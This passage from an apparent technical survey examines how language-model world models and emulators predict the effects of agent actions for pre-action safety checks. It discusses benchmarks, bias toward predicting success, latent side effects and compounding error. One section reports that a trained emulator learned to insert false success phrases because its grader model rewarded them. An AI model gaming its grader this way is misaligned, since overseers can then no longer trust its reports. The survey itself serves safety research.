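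The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with a robot that takes a teacup from a cupboard. The robot must update its belief about where the cup is, but not its beliefs about the room temperature or the position of the teapot. If a spoon was resting in the cup, it must also update its belief about where the spoon is. A robot with a vast store of beliefs can't go through all of them each time it moves its arm. Most programs of the period therefore updated only what the action was known to change and left the rest alone, a policy that McDermott named "sleeping dog". Such a program would still record the spoon as being in the cupboard after the robot had taken it out with the cup.

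Limiting the robot to relevant consequences is difficult because what is relevant depends on the task. If the robot is making tea, it matters that it can now fill the cup, and if it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the shelf underneath is now bare. The designer could write rules for recognizing each context, but Hubert Dreyfus objected that those rules would depend on a wider context, and so on without end. Fodor argued that no fact can be excluded in advance, because any fact might bear on an action's consequences. He compared the robot's difficulty to Hamlet's problem of knowing "when to stop thinking".

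McDermott answered that people also fail to foresee consequences, even when they have all the information, as beginners at chess often do. On this view, a program that stops thinking too early is no worse than a person. Fodor replied that this doesn't explain where the program should stop. Shanahan adds that someone who only wants to build useful programs, and makes no claim about human thought, can set the philosophical objections aside.

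For a pre-action check, both sides seem right about different cases. Reiter's method is enough if somebody has fixed the list of relevant properties in advance. In finance-02, nobody knows what belongs on the list, which is much closer to Fodor's worry. McDermott's appeal to human error also has less force here than it has for agents in general, because a check may catch what a planner overlooks, but no later step catches what the check overlooks. An engineer can still make progress without a theory of relevance. A crude rule, such as searching every scheduled job and permission for the account's name, would catch many dependencies, though not one that uses a stored key under another name.

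### Language models and indirect effects

A language model has no axioms, so nobody has to write out what each action leaves unchanged. It has also learned a great deal in training about cups, spoons and payment runs, and it may well mention the spoon without a rule about spoons. In that respect it does better than the robots Fodor had in mind. But a forecast in words is still finite, and the gate treats any effect the forecast omits as absent, as the law of inertia did in logic. Shanahan notes that some philosophers have argued that the frame problem arises for neural networks too. Researchers can test whether it does in practice.

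*ActionReasoningBench* (Handa, Dolin and colleagues, 2024) is an early test of whether models can tell what would be true after up to 19 actions in a row. It uses eight small worlds from planning competitions. In one, a robot arm stacks blocks. Some questions include properties that depend on other properties. A block is "clear" if no block is on top of it, and "stable" if it is clear and on the table, so lifting one block can make another stable. Some of these dependencies form chains four levels deep.

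Without the added properties, GPT-4o correctly listed the effects of an action in 76–83% of cases. With them, it gave no fully correct answer to any question that required a list. It frequently left out the dependent properties, although the prompt had explained them. It correctly marked 57–81% of statements as true or false, but guessing would give about 50%. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained for longer reasoning, scored 18.4% on the lists. That figure is rough, because the published margins of error imply that it was 7 answers out of 38. Handa and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o had seen the original puzzles in training and repeated their standard effects, in which case its zero on the lists was due to memorization as much as inability. Both models are now long out of date.

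The same benchmark showed something like the frame problem. As the sequence of actions grew longer, the models became less accurate on questions about facts that never change in these worlds, such as which locations are connected. Their accuracy held steady on properties that the actions changed directly. Handa and colleagues suggest that the constant facts may get lost in a long text because no action ever mentions them.

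*ProRAC* (Wu and Liu, 2025) tried to reduce such errors by making a language model go through the actions one at a time. For each action, the model gets the current state and a manually written description of the world's rules, checks whether the action is possible, and writes out the complete new state. A final call answers the question from the last state. In a world of vehicles with limited fuel, this raised DeepSeek-V3's score on questions about effects from 52% with a plain prompt to 100%, although a prompt with two worked examples reached 91%. But in a world where a robot moves around a grid, GPT-4o's score on questions about the whole state fell from 80% to 53%, perhaps because the long list of connected squares was hard to carry from one state to the next.

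When Wu and Liu read through the wrong answers, they recognized the three classical problems:

- Objects that had nothing to do with an action changed anyway, or objects that the action should have changed stayed the same. They link this to the frame problem.
- After the robot moved a block from the top of another block to the table, the model recorded that the moved block was clear and overlooked that the block underneath was now clear as well. This is a plain ramification error.
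- The model declared a possible action impossible, either because it failed to see that the conditions were met or because it invented an extra one. They link this to the qualification problem.

The last match is loose, because the classical worry was about conditions that nobody had listed, and here the prompt listed all of them. The classical error was also undue confidence that an action would work, whereas the error here is undue doubt. That could be just as dangerous in a pre-action check, since a world model that wrongly predicts that a deletion will fail will predict no harm from it. Wu and Liu give no counts for the three kinds of error, and they found labelling mistakes in ActionReasoningBench that make its exact scores less reliable. They call the domains toys and argue that models that fail there are unlikely to do well in the open world.

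### SIMMER

In *SIMMER*, Lu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) asked six language models to write complete plans for 100 cooking tasks in a simulated kitchen with 77 actions and 262 objects. Each model received a specification of where everything was and what each action required and changed, so it did not have to infer the kitchen's current state. A program called the executor then ran each plan step by step and recorded two kinds of failure. An immediate failure blocks a step, such as when the robot tries to pick up an egg while its hand is full. A latent failure occurs even though the steps succeed, such as when the robot slices raw chicken on a board and later slices salad on the same board, leaving bacteria on the salad. The executor tracks contamination, but the sample of action rules printed in the paper does not mention it, and the model has to account for it unprompted.

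In their March 2026 tests, Lu and colleagues also prompted the model to imagine the result of each step before committing to it and to revise the step if something would go wrong. They call this counterfactual foresight simulation. There were 100 tasks, so each percentage point is one plan.

| Model | Plans without any failure | Plans with a latent failure | Without any failure, foresight prompt | With a latent failure, foresight prompt |
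|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 13% | 56% | 54% | 17% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17% | 32% | 24% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11% | 29% | 52% | 20% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1% | 48% | 26% | 35% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 1% | 46% | 1% | 37% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 52% | 0% | 43% |

In one of GPT-5.4's ordinary plans, the robot handled raw bacon, then touched the bread with unwashed hands, and left the stove on. With the foresight prompt, the robot handled the bread first and turned the stove off before serving. Missed contamination, a ramification in the classical sense, was the most common latent failure across the models. Leaving an appliance on was also common, and it resembles a frame error because the plan doesn't account for the stove staying on until someone turns it off.

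Part of the gain in the foresight results may come from extra reasoning rather than from simulating harms before acting. GPT-5.4 ran at low reasoning effort in the ordinary condition and at high effort with the foresight prompt, and Claude Opus 4.6 had extended thinking only with the foresight prompt. Gemini 3 Flash, whose settings stayed the same, improved much less.

A more telling experiment split the foresight prompt in two. When GPT-5.4 was told only to track the state, its immediate failures fell from 1.75 to 0.69 per plan, but its latent failures barely changed, at 1.13 compared with 1.11. When it was told only to check for hazards, latent failures halved to 0.55. The hazard check in the published prompt gives examples: touching ready-to-eat food after unwashed fruit, using one cutting board for raw meat and vegetables, and serving uncooked eggs. These are largely the hazards the executor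 checks for. In another method, the model drafted a plan and then revised it once against a checklist of similar hazards. This left latent failures in 14% of GPT-5.4's plans and 16% of Claude Opus 4.6's, slightly better than the foresight prompt and apparently without the extra reasoning effort, but it did little for Gemini.

The models mostly had the information that raw chicken contaminates a cutting board and could act on it when prompted, but nothing led them to use it at the right step. This is Fodor's problem more than McCarthy's. The prompts helped because people had already decided which effects were relevant. Those effects are easy to list for a kitchen, but a list for finance-02 would have to include the dependency that nobody knew about. Newer models seem to have the same problem. In the E-Ledger experiments, GPT-5.6 Terra completed more tasks safely only once it had the hidden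 rules.

Feedback from the environment didn't prevent latent failures either. Lu and colleagues used two established methods, ReAct and Inner Monologue, to let GPT-5.4 act one step at a time and read the updated state after each step. Immediate failures almost disappeared, falling to 0.06 per plan with ReAct and 0.28 with Inner Monologue, but latent failures rose from 1.11 to 1.98 and 1.91. The feedback contained no sign of the latent failures, and the extra steps that the model took to recover from blocked actions gave it more chances to contaminate something. LLM+P, in which a language model translates the task into a formal planning language for a classical planner to solve, failed on all 100 tasks. Lu and colleagues blame the translation for missing the implicit constraints.

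The executor also depends on a list. In the published pseudocode, its final audit checks for contaminated, uncooked or unwashed food and for appliances left on. Lu and colleagues' example of a latent failure is a cake made without baking powder, where the mixing and baking succeed but the cake doesn't rise. Nothing in the pseudocode would catch this, so a plan that produces a flat cake could count as free of failures.

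## Emulators that predict success too readily

In SIMMER's latent failures, every step worked, but the models did not account for the steps' side effects. An emulator can make the same mistake. It can also predict that a step will work when the real environment would return an error, which matters whenever a later step depends on that one.

### How an emulator writes a response

An emulator receives a description of the environment, the session so far and the proposed action. It then writes the environment's response one likely token at a time. If its input doesn't show whether the action will work, the choice between "deleted" and "error" depends largely on how such exchanges usually went in its training text.

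Suppose that 95% of account deletions succeed, and that the emulator has no information that distinguishes the other 5%. A perfectly trained emulator gives success a probability of 95% every time. If it always writes the most likely response, it predicts success for every deletion, so it is right 95% of the time but misses every failure. If it samples its response according to its probabilities, it correctly predicts 5% of the failures, but its overall accuracy falls to 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 90.5%. A developer who tunes for overall accuracy will therefore prefer the emulator that never predicts a failure. Most systems choose responses in a way that falls between these two methods. The tests in *Qwen-AgentWorld* used a sampling temperature of 0.6, which would raise a 95% chance to about 99% if a single token decided the outcome.

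Suppose that in the earlier plan to copy a mailbox to a full archive and then delete the account, the account is finance-02, which the payment run uses.

| Action | Emulator's response | Real response | Real state afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the mailbox | Copy complete | Error: archive full | No copy exists |
| Delete finance-02 | Account deleted | Account deleted | Mailbox lost, payment run cannot sign in |

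The emulator wrongly predicts that the copy will succeed, so the check treats the deletion as reversible. The emulator's response to the deletion is correct word for word, but a check based only on that response will miss the payment run. Even without access to the archive, an emulator could account for the risk that the copy fails. If one copy in ten fails and losing the mailbox is certain to be harmful, the estimated probability of harm from the lost mailbox alone is 0.10, and a gate with a threshold of 0.05 blocks the plan. If the emulator puts the chance of failure at 1%, the estimate is 0.01 and the gate allows the plan.

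### Qwen-AgentWorld

The Qwen team released Qwen-AgentWorld in June 2026 in two sizes, with 35 billion and 397 billion parameters. It emulates tool calls, web search, terminals, software projects, Android phones, websites and desktop computers. The team used more than ten million recorded interactions and trained the model in three stages:

1. The model learned to predict recorded responses token by token. It also read reference texts on subjects such as law, medicine and cybersecurity, since emulating a hospital's system takes some medical knowledge.
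2. It learned to reason about what an action would do before writing the response, from 7,094 worked examples. A general reasoning model had made three attempts at each, and the team kept the best attempt if it scored well enough.
3. In reinforcement learning on about 92,000 examples, the model wrote responses and received a reward for good ones. Nine-tenths of the weight went to grades from another language model and one-tenth to programs that checked specific facts.

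The team built AgentWorldBench to measure fidelity, using 2,170 steps from sessions in which agents worked in real environments. A language model compares each predicted response with the real one and grades it on format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and overall quality. The output of a calculation must match exactly, but content that existed before the session, such as a file the agent has never opened, only has to be plausible, because the emulator has no way to know it.

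That rule is a fair way to score the emulator, but it makes the score less useful for judging a safety check. Suppose the office agent searches the scheduled jobs for finance-02 and the emulator returns an empty list. Because the list is plausible, it could earn full marks even if the real search would have found the payment run.

The larger model averaged 58.7 out of 100, compared with 54.7 for the model it was trained from and 58.3 for GPT-5.4, the best of the others. Three judge models ranked the emulators in nearly the same order, and all three gave factual accuracy the lowest scores of the five qualities.

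*Qwen-AgentWorld* also reports a separate test of whether the emulator predicts errors. The test used steps where the real environment had returned an error for a definite reason, such as an attempt to delete a file that didn't exist. Programs then checked whether the emulator's response contained a suitable error.

| Emulator | Tool calls | Terminal | Software projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 35B, before the training | 64.9% | 50.0% | 30.3% |
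| Qwen-AgentWorld, 35B | 68.9% | 67.3% | 60.1% |
| Qwen3.5, 397B, before the training | 73.6% | 65.7% | 56.7% |
| Qwen-AgentWorld, 397B | 75.7% | 77.7% | 62.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.5% | 88.7% | 65.4% |

Even GPT-5.4 missed about a third of the errors in software projects. The test has no matching score for successful actions, so it cannot show whether the emulators did worse on failures than on successes. It also leaves out the failures that are hardest to foresee, such as those caused by a full archive that nobody has looked at, where the emulator would have no definite reason to predict an error.

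### EnvSimBench

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, May 2026) tested emulators under much easier conditions than a live check would offer. In each of the benchmark's 400 samples, the model gets the recorded state, the tool call and the tool's program code, and must write the tool's response and list every change to the state. Liu and colleagues ran the code to get the correct answers. The samples come from 167 small simulated systems, such as one that manages mutual funds, in which a GPT-4o-mini agent had taken up to 30 steps.

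The benchmark has two measures. Feedback Match requires the predicted response to match the real one character for character. Config Match requires the listed changes, once applied, to produce exactly the real new state. The table gives the range across models run without extended reasoning. The response column leaves out Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax-M2.7, which often wrote the right message without the required wrapper.

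| Kind of action | Samples | Exact response (five models) | Exact state (seven models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails with an error | 20 | 85–95% | 100% |
| Succeeds, changes nothing | 80 | 66–84% | 99–100% |
| Makes 1–2 changes | 50 | 80–96% | 22–50% |
| Makes 3–6 changes | 200 | 65–82% | 9–18% |
| Makes 7–12 changes | 50 | 26–74% | 4–28% |

The models showed little bias toward success on the failed actions. Six of the seven wrote the exact error message for 16 to 19 of the 20 failures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so for only three, mostly because of the missing wrapper, although in one case it wrote "Workout scheduled successfully" for an action that had failed. The models had the code, which showed what would trigger an error, and the state, which showed that the trigger was present. An emulator in a live check usually has neither. Twenty failures are also too few to be conclusive.

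The models left out changes far too often. Across all 300 samples in which an action changed something, they predicted the new state correctly in only 10–23% of cases. GLM-5 wrote the right response in 82% of these samples and predicted the right state in 21%, so in at least 60% its response was right but its predicted state was wrong. When an action made five or more changes, many models listed none. When the models failed on actions that made three or more changes, they omitted new records in 68–79% of the cases where the action should have created them.

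In one sample, checking a one-time password should change five fields in three places. Six of the seven models wrote the correct success message, but none got all five fields right, and GPT-5.4 listed no changes.

Config Match is a strict measure. One of the five password fields is the exact time of the check, which no model could predict without running the code. But Liu and colleagues found that such values were involved in only 23–28% of the failed predictions with three or more changes, so most failures have another explanation. Extended reasoning hardly helped, with scores of 19–25% on state-changing actions. In a larger set of 1,300 samples, accuracy fell from 53–81% for one change to 1–6% for five.

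The difficulty depends on how varied the changes are as well as how many there are. Six models correctly predicted the effects of a call that blocked ten consecutive dates in a booking calendar, because all ten changes followed one pattern. Deleting finance-02 is closer to the password case, since the login, the mailbox and the payment run each change in a different way.

### Possible causes of the bias

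The simplest explanation is that most actions in the training records succeed. Liu and colleagues tested an extreme case by training a small model only on actions that changed the state, so its training data contained no errors. On 100 samples where an action failed or changed nothing, the model got no responses right and tended to write success messages instead. The same base model got 18% right before this training, and 78% when trained on a set of 6,230 that included 1,000 failures and 1,000 harmless successes. The experiment shows that training without any failures produces the bias, but not how rare failures must be before it appears.

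The Qwen team may have deliberately removed some failures from Qwen-AgentWorld's training records. Agents often get stuck in a loop of bad output, error and retry, and the team cut these loops. It also dropped phone, web and desktop sessions with problems such as missing files or web server errors. Search sessions contained too few definite errors for the error test to cover search. Still, the trained models did better on errors than their untrained versions in all six kinds of environment the test covered, so enough failures must have remained to teach them something. The team didn't train a version on the uncut records, which would have shown how much the cuts hurt the models.

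Emulators also fill in missing facts with typical ones, and in *EnvSimBench* they did so even when they had been given the facts. In a sample about returning equipment, four models gave the item the same plausible status, which appears nowhere in the code. This biases predictions towards success only where success is typical. In another sample, the state listed a task as "in progress" and the agent marked it complete. DeepSeek-V3.2 predicted that this would cause an error because the task was already complete, probably because many real systems guard against completing a task twice.

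Trace2Env, the emulator that Long and colleagues built from recorded sessions, has two defences against filling gaps this way. It treats any fact missing from its record of the current state as unknown, not as absent. When it learns rules from old sessions, it also compares cases where an action worked with cases where it failed. This can reveal a condition the action needs, but only if the records still contain the failure. For example, one failed copy to a full archive might be enough to suggest that copying requires free space.

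The wording of a request may also affect the prediction. "Delete the unused account finance-02" presupposes that nobody uses the account, and an emulator may predict the result as if that were true. The evidence for this is indirect. Developers can tell Qwen-AgentWorld in its prompt how a session should go, for example that an installation should run out of disk space. The larger model followed such instructions in 56–63% of the text-based tests, so wording can change what it predicts. But an explicit instruction to the emulator is much stronger than optimistic wording in an agent's plan. A direct test would give an emulator the same state and the same call with and without the word "unused".

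An agent's own forecasts can favour its plan too. In one published case, an agent was setting up a mail server that rejected messages to a new mailing list. The agent predicted that changing the routing would be enough, but the server checked recipients before routing. The agent kept trying variations until time ran out. After being trained to predict the next state, it predicted the rejection and fixed the recipient list. Across a set of terminal tasks, the share of the agent's explicit predictions that came true rose from 70% to 78%.

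The clearest evidence comes from reinforcement learning, during which the Qwen team found that the model had started to add phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", because the language model grading it gave such responses higher marks. The team then required exact matches where the right answer was definite, and hid the model's reasoning from the grader. Programs that checked facts also helped, since phrasing didn't affect their scores. *Qwen-AgentWorld* doesn't give the rate of false success messages before and after these changes, so it's unclear how much the problem shrank.

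### What average accuracy hides

An emulator's bias toward predicting success barely lowers its average accuracy if failures are rare. In *False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues, 2026), the smaller Qwen-AgentWorld predicted the exit code (the number that indicates whether a program succeeded or failed) for each of 700 terminal scripts chosen to be hard. It was correct for 97% of the 612 that ended cleanly, 31% of the 13 that ended in an error and 49% of the 75 that ran out of time or memory. Its overall accuracy was 91%, but an emulator that predicted a clean exit for every script would have scored 87%.

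The emulator was right on 97% of the clean exits and 47% of all other outcomes. Averaging these two rates, so that successes and failures count equally, gives it a score of 72%, compared with 50% for an emulator that always predicts a clean exit.

The averages in *EnvSimBench* have a similar flaw. A model that never listed a change would score 25% overall, because it would match the state in all 100 samples where nothing changed. The real models scored 33–42%, and more than half of that score came from those 100 samples.

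A fair test of success bias therefore needs many real failures, scored separately from successes. If an emulator predicts 18 out of 20 failures correctly, its true rate could plausibly lie between 68% and 99%. With 180 out of 200, the range narrows to roughly 85–94%. The test should include the same call in states where it works and states where it fails, or the emulator can do well by learning which commands usually fail. It should also give the emulator only the information it would have in use. EnvSimBench supplies the full state and the code, which tests whether a model can work out an action's effect, but a live check also depends on whether the model allows for what it can't see. The test should score the predicted state separately even when an action returns no error. Otherwise, an emulator that predicted only that the deletion of finance-02 would succeed would be marked correct.

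An emulator's bias toward predicting success matters more when the agent uses the forecasts to choose among several actions, because the action with the best forecast may be the one the emulator is most wrong about. The bias also matters more in long plans, where each predicted success becomes the starting point for the next step.

### Invented failures

Emulators also sometimes predict failure when an action would succeed. In one *EnvSimBench* sample, an agent submitted three wildlife sightings and the real system accepted them all, but four models predicted that it would reject them. Three of the models called ordinary latitudes invalid. DeepSeek-V3.2 flagged the sightings as duplicates made within a minute of each other, although they were more than eleven days apart. In the sample about completing a task, Gemini 3.1 Pro and MiniMax-M2.7 also invented reasons for refusal, and neither gave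 the same reason as DeepSeek.

If the emulator wrongly predicts that a deletion will fail, the deletion looks harmless because nothing would be deleted. Wrongly predicting failure is therefore a cautious mistake only if the gate stops any action that is predicted to produce an error.

Overestimating the danger of an action that works is a different error, and it causes false alarms. For example, SafePred raised false alarms about reasonable exploration, and Caper's approver did so when it relied on forecasts.

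Pushing an emulator to predict more failures can quickly make its warnings useless. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 actions would fail, and that a retrained emulator catches 40 of them but also predicts failure for 10% of the 950 that would work. Of its 135 warnings, 95 are wrong. An office agent that stopped at every warning would abandon many more harmless deletions than failing ones, and its users might well switch the check off.

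## How errors grow over a longer forecast

To check a plan with several steps, an agent uses its world model to predict several states in a row. The first prediction starts from the environment as the agent observed it, but each later one starts from the state the model just predicted, so a mistake at one step carries into the next. Researchers call this compounding error. In the mailbox example, every prediction after the false "copy complete" starts from a state in which the company has a spare copy of the mailbox.

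The model may also become less accurate as the forecast gets longer, because it usually learned from real states and its own mistakes take it to states unlike any in its training data. *Imagine to Act* (2026) reports that an emulator of app screens scored 70.7 for quality when it predicted one step ahead and 48.8 at ten steps. A similar mismatch partly explains the drop. In training, the emulator received descriptions of each change based on a comparison of two real screens, but in a long forecast, those descriptions had to come from a written outline of the app.

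### The simplest case

Suppose that each prediction is correct 98% of the time, that errors are independent, and that a forecast never recovers from a mistake. The share of 30-step forecasts that are correct throughout is then:

0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55

At ten steps, the share of correct forecasts is 82%. To get 90% of 30-step forecasts right, the model would need to be about 99.65% accurate at each step.

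How soon a forecast goes wrong depends heavily on the environment. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026), a language model's forecasts first went wrong at about step 1.4 in one simulated world, step 2 in another and step 11 in a third. The model got none of its 24 twenty-step forecasts exactly right, while verified programs got all 24 right because a program with the correct rules stays correct over a forecast of any length. Like Reiter's axioms, such programs work only where somebody can write down all the rules.

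The 55% figure also depends on the errors being independent. If the model is wrong at every step in 2% of sessions and never wrong in the rest, its accuracy per step is still 98%, but 98% of its 30-step forecasts are correct. If no session contains more than one error, 30 × 2%, or 60%, of sessions contain an error, and only 40% of the forecasts are correct. A developer can therefore infer fairly little about long forecasts from the average accuracy per step without also knowing how the errors cluster.

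### Errors that fade and errors that spread

A later step can erase some of the emulator's mistakes, but others affect the rest of the forecast. If the emulator gets the contents of a temporary file wrong and the next step overwrites the file, the forecast is correct again. But if the emulator wrongly predicts that a search will find no jobs using finance-02, the agent plans a deletion it would otherwise have dropped, and the rest of the forecast follows from that plan.

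For states that can be measured in numbers, such as a robot's position, there is a simple rule, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits to work from 2018. Let *e* be the largest error that the model makes in one step, and let *L* be the most by which one step can multiply an existing error. After *H* steps, the total error is at most:

*e* × (1 + *L* + *L*² + … + *L*ᴴ⁻¹)

If *L* is 0.9, old errors shrink and the total error never exceeds 10*e*. If *L* is 1, the total after 30 steps is at most 30*e*. If *L* is 1.1, it can reach about 164*e*. Errors are often worse than this in office software because it has sharp thresholds. In World of Workflows, one extra asset lowered a user's clearance, so a model that miscounted the user's assets by one could be wrong about what the user was allowed to keep.

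### The simulation lemma

Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, worked out how accurate a model has to be before an agent can use it to judge a plan. They compared the real environment with a model of it and supposed that the agent follows the same policy, or rule for choosing actions, in both. Their result, the simulation lemma, limits the difference in value, which is the expected total reward. The mathematics is the same if each step brings an amount of harm instead of a reward. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the form that researchers now generally use, here with simpler symbols:

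|*V* − *V̂*| ≤ *ρ* / (1 − *γ*) + *γε* / (2(1 − *γ*)²)

- *V* is the true expected total harm from some starting state, and *V̂* is the total that the model predicts. The harm at each step lies between 0 and 1.
- *γ* is the discount factor, a number below 1 that reduces the weight of harm with each further step into the future. The effective horizon is 1/(1 − *γ*), or roughly how many steps count. It is 10 steps when *γ* is 0.9 and 20 when *γ* is 0.95.
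- *ρ* is the model's largest error about how much harm a single step does.
- *ε* is its largest error about what happens next, found by adding up the differences between the true and predicted probabilities of every next state. If the model moves 2% of the probability from one state to another, *ε* is 0.04, because one probability is 0.02 too low and the other 0.02 too high.

The second term squares the effective horizon because the model can go wrong at any step, and each error can affect all the steps after it. In a 30-step forecast without discounting, for example, an error at the first step can affect the 29 that follow, an error at the second can affect 28, and so on, for a total of 435. With 2% of the probability misplaced at each step, predicted harm can be wrong by 435 × 0.02, or 8.7, out of a possible 30. For 60 steps, it can be wrong by 35.4 out of 60, so doubling the horizon makes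 the possible error about four times as large. The first term grows only in proportion to the horizon, because a mistake about how harmful a step is affects only that step.

This bound is too pessimistic for long forecasts because, as Lobel and Parr point out, it can count the same misplaced probability repeatedly. At least 0.98³⁰, or 55%, of the probability is still in the right place after 30 steps, the same figure as in the simplest case. Their bound avoids the repeated counting and gives 7.3 for 30 steps and 24.9 for 60. Beyond 101 steps, the older bound exceeds the greatest possible harm, so it rules nothing out.

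Both bounds apply to a policy chosen in advance. Lobel and Parr show that if the agent instead picks the policy that looks best in the model, that policy can do worse than the truly best one by up to twice the relevant bound.

### Rare harms

The lemma limits the error in expected harm, which is an average over all possible outcomes, so a model can meet the accuracy requirement and still leave out a rare disaster. Suppose deleting a certain kind of account stops the payment run one time in a hundred, and the model gives this zero probability. Its *ε* for that action is 0.02, half of what the example above allowed.

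The original proof sets rare events aside in a similar way. Kearns and Singh choose a small probability, collect every path that includes a transition rarer than that, and add the most those paths could contribute to the permitted error. This is reasonable for total reward, since such paths can't add much to it, but they may matter most when checking for harm. A designer could give a disaster a much larger penalty, but in their formula the permitted error in each probability shrinks with the square of the largest possible total, so a disaster 1,000 times as bad would require a model a million times as accurate.

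A bound based on average error is even less informative. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a version of the lemma that uses the model's average error on recorded data, plus a term for how far the agent's behaviour departs from the recorded behaviour. If the data contain few deletions, a model can get every deletion wrong and still have a low average error. The office agent would rely on such a model to predict the effects of deleting forty accounts, and those predictions would be wrong.

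### From Word to World

In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how accurately language models simulate an environment over many steps. They trained two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to emulate text-based environments by predicting what each would return. The training data was 40,000 sessions each for household chores (ALFWorld), science experiments (SciWorld) and text adventures (TextWorld), and 70,000 for a shopping site (WebShop), all with GPT-4o as the agent. Seven agents then attempted tasks inside the trained emulator, and the researchers replayed the same actions in the real environment. The consistency ratio is the success rate of the replayed actions divided by the agents' success rate when they worked in the real environment from the start. The table shows the results for the Qwen emulator.

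| Environment | Single predictions exactly right | Success in the real environment | Success inside the emulator | Success when replayed | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 99.9% | 61.5% | 58.2% | 59.2% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld | 98.6% | 45.4% | 42.1% | 41.1% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 70.6% | 99.5% | 99.9% | 91.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 79.1% | 30.2% | 21.8% | 20.1% | 0.67 |

Errors did much less damage in TextWorld than the simplest case would suggest. At 70.6% accuracy per step, only 3% of ten-step forecasts would be right throughout, yet most plans still worked. Many of the errors were probably just differences in wording, since several descriptions can fit the same state. But *PatchWorld* (2026) warns that small wording errors can build up when each prediction becomes the next observation, unless the model ties its predictions to a lasting record of the state.

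The consistency ratio measures whether agents can still complete tasks. A safety check's reliability depends on how often plans that work in the emulator fail in reality, and this rate varies widely between models, which the averages don't show. In TextWorld, GPT-4o-mini completed every task inside the emulator, but 31% of its plans failed when replayed in the real environment. The failure rate was 24% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and zero for GPT-5.

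Li and colleagues suspected that weaker agents did things that GPT-4o had seldom done in the training sessions. To test this in SciWorld, they trained one emulator on 4,000 GPT-4o sessions and another on 1,000 sessions from each of four agents. With the second emulator, the consistency ratio for GPT-4o-mini, which was not one of those four, rose from 0.49 to 0.81. The average for all four agents outside the training data rose from 0.83 to 0.91, although Gemini's ratio fell from 0.92 to 0.82. Presumably, competent agents rarely delete things they shouldn't, so an emulator trained on their sessions may be least reliable for the actions that most need checking.

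### Wrong beliefs that persist

*Agentic vs. Parametric World Models* (Song and Cai, 2026) studies agents that plan using their own wrong predictions. Each task is a network of jobs, some of which depend on others, and the agent predicts how every action will change the jobs' statuses. In one example, the agent predicts that completing job 3 will also complete job 7, although job 7 is still waiting for job 4. Song and Cai propose a hybrid in which a small neural network, trained on the environment's true responses, makes its own prediction. If that prediction differs enough from the language model's, the language model has to reconsider.

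Without the network, the share of steps with an error rose from 24.0% at the first step to 39.3% at the tenth. With it, the share rose from 11.9% to 16.4%, and 83.8% of tasks were completed, up from 66.8% without it. But these results come from a program that imitates GPT-4o-mini, with settings based on just five real sessions, so the rise in errors may partly reflect how Song and Cai set it up. In a set of live runs, GPT-4o-mini got 17.6% of the statuses wrong without the network and 3.5% wrong with it, and completed every task in both cases. It was given the real state after each action, which probably kept its mistakes from building up.

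An agent can still make errors after seeing the real state, because its history contains its own reasoning as well as the environment's responses. *Agent-Editing World Model* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "task-state contamination" for unsupported assumptions and outdated plans that stay in this history and distort later decisions. For example, the office agent might write "finance-02 is unused" after reading the login dates. When it later finds the account's name in a payroll file, it might assume the file is old.

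Before each action, a trained model in their system labels the agent's reasoning and proposed action as critical, exploratory or noisy (unlikely to help), without predicting how the environment will respond. If the step is noisy, the model rewrites both the reasoning and the action, and only the new version enters the history. Across six benchmarks in web search, terminal work and software engineering, this raised Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's average score from 42.2 to 48.8, compared with 45.6 from choosing the best of three complete attempts.

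An experiment that removed parts of the system suggests that the written reasoning matters. On a set of terminal tasks, the plain agent scored 37.1%. Rewriting only the action raised this to 39.7%, rewriting only the reasoning to 40.8%, and rewriting both to 48.3%. When the agent's own model was used to judge and rewrite steps, without the special training, the score fell to 30.7%. Rewriting steps at random also gave 40.8%, so some of the gain doesn't come from finding bad steps. Sun and colleagues illustrate contamination with individual cases but don't measure how often a false belief spreads. Their scores also measure task completion, not harm avoidance.

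### Limiting the growth of errors

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reviews several remedies for compounding error and finds that none eliminates it. The most direct remedy is to observe the environment again after each step, so that every prediction starts from a real observation. In WebShop, the emulator's invented search results caused much of the drift. When Li and colleagues started the emulator from real search results, GPT-4o's consistency ratio rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. In the mailbox plan, an agent that looked in the archive after the copy command would find no copy and could stop before the deletion. But the agent has to act before it can observe the result, so this remedy is safe only while the steps are reversible. Observing again also doesn't help with effects that the agent can't see, which is why feedback failed to prevent SIMMER's latent failures.

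Developers can also shorten the forecast. According to the 2022 survey, some reinforcement learning systems forecast fewer than ten steps at a time because of the squared term in the simulation lemma. Li and colleagues used their WebShop emulator this way, predicting the result of a purchase just before the agent made it. With up to two such checks per task, all seven agents completed more tasks, though five gained about three percentage points or less. Zhao and colleagues found that a check's risk recall, the share of harmful actions it flags, fell at longer horizons. But a short forecast can miss delayed harm. If deleting finance-02 does no damage until step 20, a five-step forecast will always miss the damage, while a 20-step forecast with 98% accuracy per step has a 67% chance of being correct at every step.

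A model could instead estimate a distant risk, such as the chance that deleting finance-02 will stop this month's payments, without predicting each state in between. SafePred's long-term forecast takes roughly this approach. The best related evidence comes from simulated robots. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes a system that predicts several future steps at once, so that no prediction depends on an earlier one. It reports that the system performed 44% better than models that predict one step at a time. Nobody seems to have tested whether language models judge distant harm better this way. A direct estimate also gives a reviewer no intermediate steps to check, and training a model to make such estimates would require many records of actions whose harm appeared much later.

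## How people and other agents respond to the action

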